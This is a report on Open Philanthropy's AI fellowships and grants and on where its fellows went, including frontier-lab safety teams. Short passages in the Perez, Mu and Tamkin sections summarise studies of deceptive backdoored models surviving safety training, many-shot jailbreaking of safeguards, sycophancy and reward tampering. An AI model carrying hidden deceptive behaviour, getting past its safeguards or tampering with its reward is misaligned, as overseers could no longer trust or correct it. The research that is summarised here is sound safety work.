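# Open Philanthropy's fellowships, career grants and university funding as routes into AI lab safety research

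## What did Open Philanthropy fund, and why might it lead to lab jobs?

Open Philanthropy was a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who chairs the organization. From 2015 it funded work on the risks of advanced AI, and some of that money went to students and academics. Some of these people later took jobs at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their funding is fairly easy to confirm, but it is much harder to establish that it got them the jobs.

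### The funder

Tuna left *The Wall Street Journal* in 2011 to work full-time on giving the couple's fortune away, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Rather than hire staff for their foundation, Good Ventures, she and Moskovitz worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to set up a separate project, she told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organization in June 2017. For most of its history it worked mostly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The couple, who also gave money to OpenAI and invested in Anthropic early on, have so far donated more than $4 billion. Forbes India put Moskovitz's remaining wealth in late 2025 at about $11 billion, with roughly $10 billion more in the foundation.

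Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first funding of AI safety to 2015. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority (Karnofsky, 2016). He was most concerned about "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy based the case for funding this work on the three criteria it applied to every cause: importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little others already spend). In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky rated AI risk high on importance and neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. He called it a larger bet than the organization was placing on any other area that year, though not necessarily in dollars.

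When hardly anyone works on a problem, there are few organizations to fund, so a funder has to start with people. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early money went mainly to talent pipelines and young research centres because the field was so small. The two things holding the work back at first were a lack of talent and a lack of clarity about what anyone should do.

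The new name reflects a change in whose money the organization handles. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025. As a result of the change, each cause now has its own fund and page of featured grants, whereas Coefficient Giving used to keep one central database.

According to its own figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The next largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in 2025 was Longview Philanthropy, at about $60 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest that relies partly on estimates.

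These totals cover research organizations as well as training, so they don't measure spending on students. They also come after most of the awards that matter for tracing careers, since someone now established at a lab probably received funding from the much smaller budgets of earlier years.

### Three kinds of funding

The Open Phil AI Fellowship gave PhD students several years of support, in five classes from 2018 to 2022. Open Philanthropy chose the fellows itself.

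Career grants funded individuals to study, do an internship or change careers. Open Philanthropy first offered them as early-career funding and later as career development and transition funding. Applicants could be students or people with jobs who wanted time to retrain.

University research grants went to an institution for a professor's group or a research centre, which then supported students and postdocs. Open Philanthropy's public list of grants includes, for example, $775,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for the InterACT Lab, a research group. The funder judges the professor, who then judges the students. A doctoral student can therefore be supported by the grant without applying to the funder, and perhaps without knowing where the money came from.

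Alongside this funding, the funder supported a wider effort it calls capacity building, which aims to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem. Its capacity building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, mostly with AI in mind, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by one of the team's grantmakers. The team pays for career advice, student groups, workshops and training programs such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. One person can go through several of these and also hold a personal grant, so it is hard to credit any single award with the result.

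### What a lab's safety team wants

A safety team is a group inside a frontier lab whose main task is alignment, interpretability, robustness, dangerous-capability evaluation or related safeguards. Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations to explain its answers. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour reliable when the input is strange or hostile. Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do things such as build a weapon or break into a computer network. Other groups at the lab do capabilities research, which mainly aims to make models more powerful or useful. Safety and capabilities research require many of the same skills, so a job at a lab does not by itself show that a person works on safety.

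Much of the work is running experiments on large models, and the hiring criteria reflect that. Publications show that a candidate can finish a research project. Engineering skill matters because these experiments need a lot of code, most of which fails the first time. References from researchers the team already trusts cover what a paper cannot show, such as how much of it the candidate did. Candidates who know the safety literature don't need to be taught which problems are open and which ideas have already failed. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for junior grantmakers rather than lab researchers, lists similar credentials: co-authored papers, a relevant education, earlier mentorship programs and work at a safety organization. The same credentials seem to count across the field.

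Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, described his own route in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. After his undergraduate degree, he almost accepted a full-time offer from Jane Street, a trading firm. Instead, he spent a year on three internships in a row, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at DeepMind and at a Berkeley centre for AI safety research. He estimates that none of the three produced much of value to the world, but at DeepMind he learned real skills and began to see safety research as an actual career. He then received a job offer from Anthropic.

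If a grant helps someone reach a lab job, it probably does so early, while they are still building a track record and have easier ways to make a living. Pay is unlikely to be the obstacle later. Berger's letter says that people working on safety at the big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year, which no charity intends to match.

### How a grant could alter a hire

The money may simply keep people in research who would otherwise have left. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had a personal grant in 2022 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is separate from Open Philanthropy and much smaller. He had wanted to work on AI safety but worried about whether it was financially responsible and how it would affect his chances of a stable career. He recalled that those concerns no longer seemed a big deal once he had the grant. This effect should be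 strongest for people between jobs or outside a university, and weaker for PhD students in machine learning, at least in the United States, where a department or adviser usually already covers tuition and a stipend.

For those students, the freedom to choose a topic probably matters more. A student paid from an adviser's grant tends to work on whatever the grant is for. With her own funding, she can work on a safety question that nobody in the department is paying for, publish on it, and know the literature by the time she applies for jobs. A university research grant has a similar effect because it gives the adviser money for safety research. A student who is already set on safety research and has a willing adviser gains little from either.

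Grants can also help recipients meet people in the field. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, credits members of a Harvard student group, the Harvard AI Safety Team, with noticing him and pressing him to apply for things. These included an interpretability bootcamp, through which he met researchers in the field, and an internship at Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety lab. He thought the group's attention had made a real difference. His story supports the idea that contacts lead to lab jobs, but it is only indirect evidence about fellowships or career grants because he credits a student group. An award can provide such contacts only if it comes with workshops, a mentor or a place in a research group.

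Finally, an award can signal quality to recruiters, because it shows that a selective and informed funder has already reviewed the candidate's application and liked it. This should help most with a first internship, when recruiters have little else to go on. By the end of a PhD, they can read the candidate's papers. The signal should be weakest for university grants, since the funder never assessed the student. An award can also encourage the recipient. Hobbhahn said his grant was a motivational boost because "someone else thought I'm good enough to bet some money on."

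### What the money changed

Suppose Maya, a second-year PhD student in machine learning, wins a fellowship, moves from image recognition to interpretability, and three years later joins the safety team at a frontier lab. How much of this should the funder attribute to the fellowship?

The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. The fellowship had a large effect on Maya's career if she would otherwise have gone to a trading firm or into capabilities research, and none if she would have taken exactly the same job anyway. An intermediate case is that she would have reached the same job later. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that being around people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner.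 If a grant brings Maya to the lab half a year early, it adds half a year of her work, which may be well worth the money but is much less than a whole career.

A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that arises because a program picked people already likely to succeed. The panel chose Maya for her strong early papers, her well-regarded adviser and her evident interest in AI risk, and labs hire for the same things. As an invented example, if 30 in every 100 fellows join safety teams, compared with 2 in every 100 machine learning PhD students overall, the gap is 28. If 25 of those 100 fellows would have joined a safety team without funding, the fellowship accounts for only 5 of the 28 and selection for the other 23, so the gap greatly overstates the fellowship's effect. The 30 is easy to count, and the 2 can be counted with some effort, but measuring the fellowship's effect also requires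 the 25, which nobody can observe directly.

Displacement is a separate problem even if the fellowship changed Maya's life. It occurs when a funded person takes a post that another qualified person would otherwise have filled. If the team had one opening and a good runner-up, it has as many researchers as it would have had without her, and the lab gains the difference between her work and the runner-up's. The gain to the world also depends on where the runner-up went. If he joined another safety team that could not otherwise fill its post, the field gains nearly one researcher, but if he moved into capabilities research, the gain shrinks and could even become negative.

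But if the lab would have left the post empty for lack of a good candidate, Maya displaced nobody. Berger thinks that by early 2025 the main limits on technical safety research were funding and talent, which would suggest that good runners-up were scarce. He was describing the whole field, though, and the labs may well have had more candidates than other employers because of the salaries they offered.

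In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to the summer program that grew into MATS. Coefficient Giving cites the program's report that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the biggest companies. It also puts the admission rate at between 4% and 7%. A program this selective can fill its places with people who would have entered the field anyway, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much MATS changed their careers.

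A list of former Open Philanthropy fellows with jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI has the same problem. It shows only that the funder and the labs chose some of the same people. To show that the money caused the hiring, someone would need to reasonably estimate where those people would have gone without it, for instance by following applicants the funder rejected who were about as promising as Maya.

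## How did the AI Fellowship work, and whom did it choose?

Open Philanthropy named its AI fellows and published a short biography of each, so the fellowship is easier to examine than career grants or university research grants. Because the biographies date from around the time of the award, they show what fellows had done before the money could have helped them, which in some cases was a great deal.

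### What fellows received

Fellows received a $40,000 annual stipend, $10,000 a year for research, and their tuition and fees, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Full-time PhD students in AI or machine learning in any country could apply. Support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, so a student chosen in their second year would get about four years. Over a full five years, the stipend and research money alone came to $250,000. The terms were the same in the previous round, according to Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*.

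The terms loosened a little in the last round. Asya Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), a notice to a mailing list for women in machine learning, offered up to five years of support, with the possibility of renewal. The old cut-off would have left little support for Adam Gleave, who was already in his fifth year when he joined the 2022 class. Bergal also welcomed students who already had funding but liked the program's mission and community. They would mainly gain the freedom to choose a topic and the chance to meet the other fellows.

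Open Philanthropy hoped the fellows would form a community. It planned gatherings once or twice a year where they could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers with similar interests, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. It repeated this plan for the next three classes but left it out of the 2022 announcement. If the fellowship gave students contacts who later helped them find jobs, they most likely met them at these gatherings. But the pandemic began about two months before Open Philanthropy announced the 2020 class, so later fellows may have met less often, or only online.

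### A broad mandate

Fellows did not have to work on AI safety. The 2020 call was open to students interested in any AI research topic. Open Philanthropy gave fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable, and then to "act in the way that they think is most likely to improve outcomes."

Open Philanthropy did suggest topics, though, in a list on the program's website. The list centred on alignment, including the alignment of systems much more capable than their designers. It mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so this version dates from the program's last year or so at the earliest. Most of the topics fell into three groups.

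- Reward learning means training a system on a goal that it learns from people, because many real goals are too complicated to write down. Open Philanthropy's example of a badly written goal was "maximize the amount of money in this bank account," which a very capable system might pursue by committing crimes.
- Reliability is Open Philanthropy's name for roughly what lab safety teams call robustness.
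- Interpretability research could help people predict when a model will fail. It could also let them check a learned goal before relying on it.

Lab safety teams work on much the same problems as those on Open Philanthropy's list of suggested topics. This overlap is unsurprising, since some of the technical advisers who suggested topics worked at OpenAI and Google Brain, then Google's AI research group. Open Philanthropy also named teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the groups already working on alignment. A fellow who followed the list would have gained relevant experience for a lab safety job and known where to apply. But Open Philanthropy encouraged applications on other topics too.

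### The selection criteria

Applications closed in late October, and Open Philanthropy made the awards the following April or May. In the last round, referees had an extra week to send their letters of recommendation.

Open Philanthropy listed the same four criteria for all five classes: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of the student's research. Almost any PhD fellowship would look for the first three. The fourth was specific to this program, but a student could meet it without having published on safety.

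Open Philanthropy worded this last criterion differently when it described the program to applicants. In the 2020 call, it wanted students interested in making good outcomes from transformative AI more likely. Coefficient Giving has kept a description on its website with a narrower criterion, an interest in research that makes a global catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. A student who wanted to use advanced AI to speed up medicine might meet the 2020 criterion but would struggle to meet the narrower one.

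### Numbers and cost

The table gives the latest amount Open Philanthropy stated for each class. The acceptance rates and averages use the number of fellows it named. For the first three classes, it gave only a minimum number of applicants, so the true acceptance rates are slightly lower.

| Class | Fellows named | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Amount | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
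| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | about 3.9% | $1.245 million | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | about 4.6% | $2.325 million | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | about 2.6% | $2.3 million | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | about 1.3% | $1.0 million | $200,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not stated | unknown | $1.84 million | $167,000 |
| Total | 41 | | | $8.71 million | $212,000 |

Over the first four classes, Open Philanthropy chose 30 people from more than 1,130 applications, though some people may have applied more than once. Applications roughly doubled between 2019 and 2020, and the 2021 class was half the size of the 2020 class, so by 2021 about one applicant in 80 got a place.

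The whole program cost about 5% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. The grant amounts are estimates because Open Philanthropy could not know future tuition costs or exchange rates. It revised at least two of them. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1.135 million for the first class, $110,000 less than the later figure.

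Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* has five biographies but gives the number of fellows as four. Good Ventures lists the same award as $1.3 million for five fellows, which is $300,000 more than Open Philanthropy's total. That is roughly the cost of one fellow, so one of the five probably turned the award down or gave it up early, and Open Philanthropy corrected the total without removing the biography. It isn't clear which fellow this was. Counting four fellows for 2021 raises the program's overall average to about $218,000 per fellow.

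The 2022 average is low partly because another funder shared the cost. Five of the eleven fellows (Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin and Johannes Treutlein) also won fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The two funders each paid half for these five, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. If the $1.84 million covers only Open Philanthropy's share, it equals full funding for 8.5 fellows at about $216,000 each, close to the program's overall average.

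The Future of Life Institute's own terms are almost the same. According to its *PhD Fellows*, it provides five years of tuition and fees, a $40,000 stipend in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund. These five students might therefore have had much the same support without Open Philanthropy.

### The end of the program

Open Philanthropy's list of the awards, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, ends with the class of April 2022. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have announced that it was ending the program or published a reason. Existing awards continued. Cassidy Laidlaw, one of the 2022 fellows, deferred until 2023, and five years of support for that class would last into 2027.

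A change of staff may have contributed. Daniel Dewey, the program officer who investigated the awards to the first four classes, later left, and Open Philanthropy gave him $175,000 for his own work on alignment and related field-building. The 2022 announcement doesn't name an investigator. The fellowship may have lost the person most committed to running it, but this is only a guess.

The Future of Life Institute has been more open about its own program, explaining that it is not taking applications in fall 2026 because it wants to reassess the program's direction.

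### What fellows had already done

Several members of the first class were already well known in machine learning. Noam Brown, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon, had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and had won a best paper award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Chris Maddison had won the same award in 2014. He was a founding member of AlphaGo, DeepMind's project to build a Go-playing program, and was working there as a research scientist while finishing his doctorate at Oxford. Jon Gauthier had spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI, where his advisers included OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

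The next class was similar. Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz had both won best paper awards at ICML, another leading conference, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*. Aidan Gomez was a student researcher at Google Brain, where he had worked with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. His biography mentions concern about the risks of machine learning, but his technical work was on scaling single networks towards trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is capabilities research.

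According to their biographies, at least nine of the 41 fellows had worked or trained at an AI company or in a technology company's AI group. The true number may be higher, since the biographies are short and could omit internships. Four of the nine, Alex Tamkin, Dami Choi, Ethan Perez and Stanislav Fort, were in the 2020 class. All four had spent time at Google, and Perez had also been at Facebook's AI research group, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*. None of the nine needed the fellowship as an introduction to industry research, and Maddison already had a job at a frontier lab.

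The fellows also came from a few universities. Although students anywhere could apply, 23 of the 41 were at Berkeley or Stanford and eight were at MIT or Oxford. The rest were in North America or Europe. Labs already recruit at these places, and a good student there can usually find an adviser with contacts in industry. Some fellows shared advisers. By 2020 Maddison was himself co-supervising Choi, one of that year's fellows, at the University of Toronto.

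Six fellows over the five years had not started their PhDs when Open Philanthropy chose them. One of them, Michael Janner in the 2018 class, had not yet received his bachelor's degree. An early award could have made more difference to these students than to someone like Brown.

### From machine learning to alignment

None of the seven biographies in the 2018 class mentions alignment, but three of the fellows worked on related problems. Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make machine learning provably reliable against adversaries, Felix Berkenkamp studied how robots could learn safely, and Ruth Fong tried to explain what neural networks represent internally. The others had more general interests. Brown worked on strategic reasoning, Maddison on statistical inference, Janner on flexible problem-solving, and Gauthier on how people acquire and understand language.

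By 2022, seven of the eleven biographies used "alignment" or a related word. Lauro Langosco named it as his main research interest, and Jenner wanted methods of aligning AI with human values that would still work on arbitrarily powerful systems. Two fellows who did not use the word also worked on safety. Gleave studied how AI systems fail against hostile opponents, and Treutlein wanted systems to stay safe as they became more capable. The class still included basic science. Daniel Kunin used ideas from physics to study how neural networks learn.

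The fellowship's shift toward alignment came late. From 2019 to 2021, only one biography in each class mentions alignment: Smitha Milli's in 2019, Dan Hendrycks's in 2020 and Collin Burns's in 2021.

Counting words is a crude way to measure the fellows' interests, because alignment had become a more common term by 2022 and students with the same interests might have described them differently four years earlier. Qian Huang, one of the seven, used the word to mean making machine reasoning resemble human reasoning, which is slightly different from the problem Open Philanthropy had in mind. The Future of Life Institute also supported four of the seven, so part of the change may reflect the partnership. Open Philanthropy did not publish how many people applied in 2022 or what their interests were, so the change could have come from the pool of applicants rather than from Open Philanthropy's preferences.

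Even so, both the students' backgrounds and their vocabulary had changed. Chen, Jenner and Langosco had already chosen AI safety before they became fellows, as all three had worked or interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley centre for AI safety research.

Open Philanthropy denied that it was mainly funding safety researchers in the earlier classes. Catherine Olsson, who worked there on technical AI grants and co-investigated the 2020 awards, wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers." The person she was answering replied that the justification for funding them must then be quite different. That seems right, because funding committed safety students produces more safety research if they would otherwise have to work on something else, while funding strong machine learning researchers with broader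 interests is a bet that some of them will turn to safety later.

Open Philanthropy seems to have shifted from mostly funding researchers in other areas of AI to mostly funding people already headed for safety research by 2022. If an early fellow such as Brown later joined a safety team, the fellowship might have helped cause that change of direction. A 2022 fellow such as Jenner was more likely to end up in safety, but also more likely to have done so without the award.

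## Where did the AI Fellows go?

At least four of the 41 AI fellows joined a frontier lab after their awards: Ethan Perez, Alex Tamkin, Collin Burns and Jesse Mu. Public sources clearly place two of them, Perez and Burns, on a safety team. Only eight fellows' careers had been traced as of October 2026, so both counts are minimums. The 33 fellows still to be traced include Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who were already interested in safety when they won their awards.

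The eight are not a typical sample. Perez, Tamkin, Burns and Mu were among the fellows most likely to have gone into lab safety work, and the other four were all in the 2018 class. Half of the eight joined labs, but that is almost no evidence about the share of all 41 fellows who did.

### The sorting rule

Each fellow goes into one of six groups, based on their first main post after the award:

- frontier lab safety team
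- other frontier lab research
- company founder
- university, including postdocs
- nonprofit or government
- other or unknown, which includes research at companies that are not frontier labs

A main post is a job the fellow took after finishing or leaving the PhD and kept for at least three months. Internships don't count, nor does a lab job the fellow already had at the time of the award.

Labs rarely publish team rosters, so the number of fellows on safety teams depends on how much evidence is required. A strict count includes a fellow only if a source names their safety team or describes safety as their main work at the lab. A loose count also includes any fellow at a frontier lab who has co-written safety research there.

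The table shows the eight careers as of October 2026. Several of the personal pages it draws on are undated, so some of these people may have since changed jobs.

| Fellow | Class | First main post | Latest known post | Group (strict reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Postdoc, Berkeley | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | University |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Assistant professor, Toronto, from 2020 | Same post, on leave | University |
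| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | Postdoc, University of California, San Francisco | Same post | University |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Research scientist, Bosch (earliest known) | Same post in April 2024 | Other |
| Ethan Perez | 2020 | Research scientist, Anthropic, from 2022 | Leads a safety team at Anthropic | Lab safety team |
| Alex Tamkin | 2020 | Researcher, Anthropic (earliest known) | Same employer | Other lab research |
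| Collin Burns | 2021 | Superalignment researcher, OpenAI, by December 2023 | Anthropic from December 2024; present post unknown | Lab safety team |
| Jesse Mu | 2021 | Technical staff, Anthropic (earliest known) | Same post | Other lab research |

### Ethan Perez

Perez is the clearest case. When he won the award in 2020, he was a PhD student at New York University, looking for ways to train models to answer questions that people cannot. The usual method of showing a model many correct answers fails here because nobody can supply them.

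Ethan Perez wrote his thesis on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models and joined Anthropic in 2022, according to a profile by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Besides Open Philanthropy, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, supported his PhD, according to his profile on the website of the research organization FAR.AI. He had also spent time at DeepMind.

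One line of Perez's safety research follows directly from his PhD question. In "AI safety via debate," two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. If this works, people could supervise answers they couldn't check alone. Perez's list of his main results includes evidence that debate is useful.

Most of the other work on his list is about finding ways models fail. Perez introduced automated red teaming, which uses one language model to write questions that expose faults in another. He also worked on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and helped show that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer. He helped start research on "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous flaw to study it. He later helped develop constitutional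 classifiers, filters against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

Perez now leads an Anthropic team that works on safety topics including AI control and adversarial robustness, according to MATS's *Ethan Perez*. AI control aims to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if its developers have failed to align it. Perez counts as a safety team member under either reading.

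### Collin Burns

Burns was about to start a PhD at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2021, but he already had contacts in the field. He lists two 2021 papers with Dan Hendrycks, a 2020 fellow, and Jacob Steinhardt, Hendrycks's adviser. Both introduced tests for language models, one covering many academic subjects and the other mathematics.

His best-known paper from Berkeley, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, came out in 2023. It describes an attempt to tell whether a statement is true from a model's internal computations, without relying on its written output. A method like this could help catch a model that gives false answers.

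By the end of 2023 Burns was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on aligning models more capable than people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied the problem that human supervisors may not be able to tell whether such a model's work is any good. No such model existed to experiment on, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and trained a stronger model on the weak model's answers, which were often wrong. The stronger model usually did better than the weak one, though not as well as it did when trained on correct answers. Burns was the first of twelve authors.

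As at Berkeley, his research interests in early 2024 included ways of making language models honest without human-labelled answers, according to OpenAI's *Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024), a page for a talk he gave.

Burns moved to Anthropic in December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile as reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It isn't clear which team he joined, so the strict count includes him only because of his time at OpenAI.

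In April 2026 the Commerce Department then chose Burns to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, but he soon lost the post. Accounts differ on how. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, described Burns as "ousted just four days into his tenure," and Fortune (2026) also reported a dismissal. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still in onboarding when the department selected someone else, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration.

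MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that officials removed Burns after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. If so, he lost the job because of lab experience that should have helped qualify him to evaluate frontier models.

By all of these accounts, Burns was at CAISI too briefly for it to count as a main post, or for him to be an example of a fellow who took lab experience into government. His homepage doesn't name a current employer.

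It is also unclear how much fellowship money Burns received. One member of the 2021 class apparently declined the award or gave it up early, and that could have been Burns or any of the three others besides Mu, who credits the fellowship with supporting his PhD. Burns left Berkeley for OpenAI within three years of the award, and neither his homepage nor OpenAI's profile of him mentions the fellowship. This is weak evidence, since short profiles leave out a lot.

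### Jesse Mu and Alex Tamkin

Mu and Tamkin both work at Anthropic, but it is unclear whether they are on a safety team. They had the same PhD adviser at Stanford, Noah Goodman, and wrote a paper together in 2022 about helping models learn the task their trainers intended.

Mu received his PhD in 2023, according to an undated copy of his homepage, which also lists support from the National Science Foundation and stays at DeepMind and Facebook's AI research group. His work as a student was only partly about safety. In 2020, before his award, he co-wrote an interpretability paper that described in words what a network's individual neurons respond to. Two of his later papers are closer to capabilities research. One, known as STaR, improved a model's reasoning by training it on its own successful attempts, and the other compressed prompts so that models could process them with less computation.

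At Anthropic he worked on two well-known safety papers. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that deceptive behaviour deliberately trained into language models can survive standard safety training, so a developer who finds such behaviour cannot assume that more training has removed it. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) showed that people can get past a model's safeguards by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

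Mu was third of 39 authors on the first paper and ninth of 34 on the second. Perez was an author of both. *Sleeper Agents* also lists Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former leader, as an author alongside the two fellows.

Someone listed so high among 39 authors has usually done a large part of the work, so Mu was probably on a safety team at the time. But his homepage doesn't name a team, and it lists his interests as using language to train and interpret models and to help AI agents work together. He therefore counts only under the loose reading.

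The case for counting Tamkin is weaker. An undated copy of Tamkin's homepage gives three examples of projects that he started or helped lead at Anthropic:

- Clio analyses how people use AI systems while protecting their privacy.
- The Anthropic Economic Index tracks the effects of AI on the economy.
- Claude Artifacts is an interface for working with Anthropic's model.

The first two are research on social impacts. Such research can support safety, for instance if usage data reveals an unexpected kind of misuse. But its main purpose is to find out how AI affects people and the economy, and a company could do it very well without making its models any safer. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* lists Societal Impacts and Economics as separate teams, alongside Alignment, Interpretability and a Frontier Red Team that stress-tests models. Only the last three fit the definition of a safety team reasonably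 well. Artifacts is a product feature that makes the model more useful rather than safer.

Tamkin has also worked on safety. He was one of 14 authors, again including Perez, of *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper listed by the computer science bibliography dblp. It investigated whether a model that learns minor ways of gaming its training, such as flattery, might go on to tamper with its own reward. FAR.AI's profile *Alex Tamkin* also lists a 2023 interpretability paper on making a network's internal states easier to read and steer. These papers are enough to count him under the loose reading, though one could reasonably object that co-writing a few papers doesn't make someone a member of a safety team. Without him, the loose count falls from four to three.

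### Fellows outside the frontier labs

Raghunathan and Berkenkamp both kept working on problems related to safety without joining a frontier lab. Raghunathan received her PhD from Stanford in 2021, was a postdoc at Berkeley, and is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*. She is trying to build machine learning systems with guarantees of reliable behaviour, much as she was when Open Philanthropy chose her. Open Philanthropy has since helped fund her research group, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, her speaker biography for the machine learning conference ICLR. If one of her students later joins a safety team, a count of the fellows' own jobs will miss the fellowship's indirect contribution.

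Berkenkamp was at Bosch, the German engineering company, in April 2024. His research fields there included safe exploration, according to Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp*. This means letting a system learn by trial and error without doing anything dangerous, and it is close to what he studied for his PhD. He goes in the "other" group because Bosch isn't a frontier lab, although his work there may have had more to do with safety than Tamkin's at Anthropic. So two of the three 2018 fellows whose research was closest to safety continued it outside the frontier labs. The third, Ruth Fong, has yet to be traced.

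Gauthier had earlier spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI, but he went on to study the human mind. He finished a PhD in cognitive science at MIT and became a postdoc at the University of California, San Francisco. His research still draws on AI. He builds computer models of how people understand and produce language, and uses them to explain brain activity.

Maddison's case shows why lab jobs held before the award need a separate rule. He worked at DeepMind two days a week during his doctorate, according to his Oxford page. He became an assistant professor at Toronto in 2020, and his CV shows a senior DeepMind post continuing alongside it. Someone who simply searched for fellows who worked at frontier labs would find him and might credit the fellowship with a job he already had. Nothing in his record suggests that the DeepMind post was on a safety team.

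Maddison may now belong in a different group. The University of Toronto lists him as on leave. *Chris Maddison*, his entry in the online business directory The Org, lists him as a co-founder of Persistence Bio since November 2023 and dates his departure from DeepMind to June 2025. The directory may be wrong, but the company would fit his interest in building AI models for medicine and biology. He stays in the university group because the rule uses the first main post.

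There is partial evidence for one more fellow, Hendrycks. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) is the September 2026 issue of a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Hendrycks probably belongs in the nonprofit group, but the counts exclude him because a byline doesn't establish his job or start date.

### Counts by class

The table below counts first main posts. The two safety team columns overlap, because the loose reading includes everyone who meets the strict one.

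| Class | Fellows named | Traced | Safety team (strict) | Safety team (loose) | University | Other | Still to trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2019 | 8 | 0 | – | – | – | – | 8 |
| 2020 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | 0 | – | – | – | – | 11 |
| Total | 41 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 33 |

Across the whole program, at least two of the 41 fellows (5%) went to a lab safety team under the strict reading, and at least four (10%) under the loose one. The true shares could be several times higher. For example, if a third of the remaining 33 had also joined safety teams, the loose total would be 15 (37%).

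The figures are most informative for the 2018 class. None of the four fellows traced went to a lab safety team, so at most three of the seven could have. That maximum would include Noam Brown and Michael Janner, whose biographies describe general AI research. For the 2021 class, the loose share is at least two in five.

Later classes may well have been more likely to go into lab safety, given how the fellows' interests changed. But the comparison between classes is unfair, because the four fellows traced from 2020 and 2021 were likely lab researchers to begin with, and the other eleven in those classes may have gone elsewhere.

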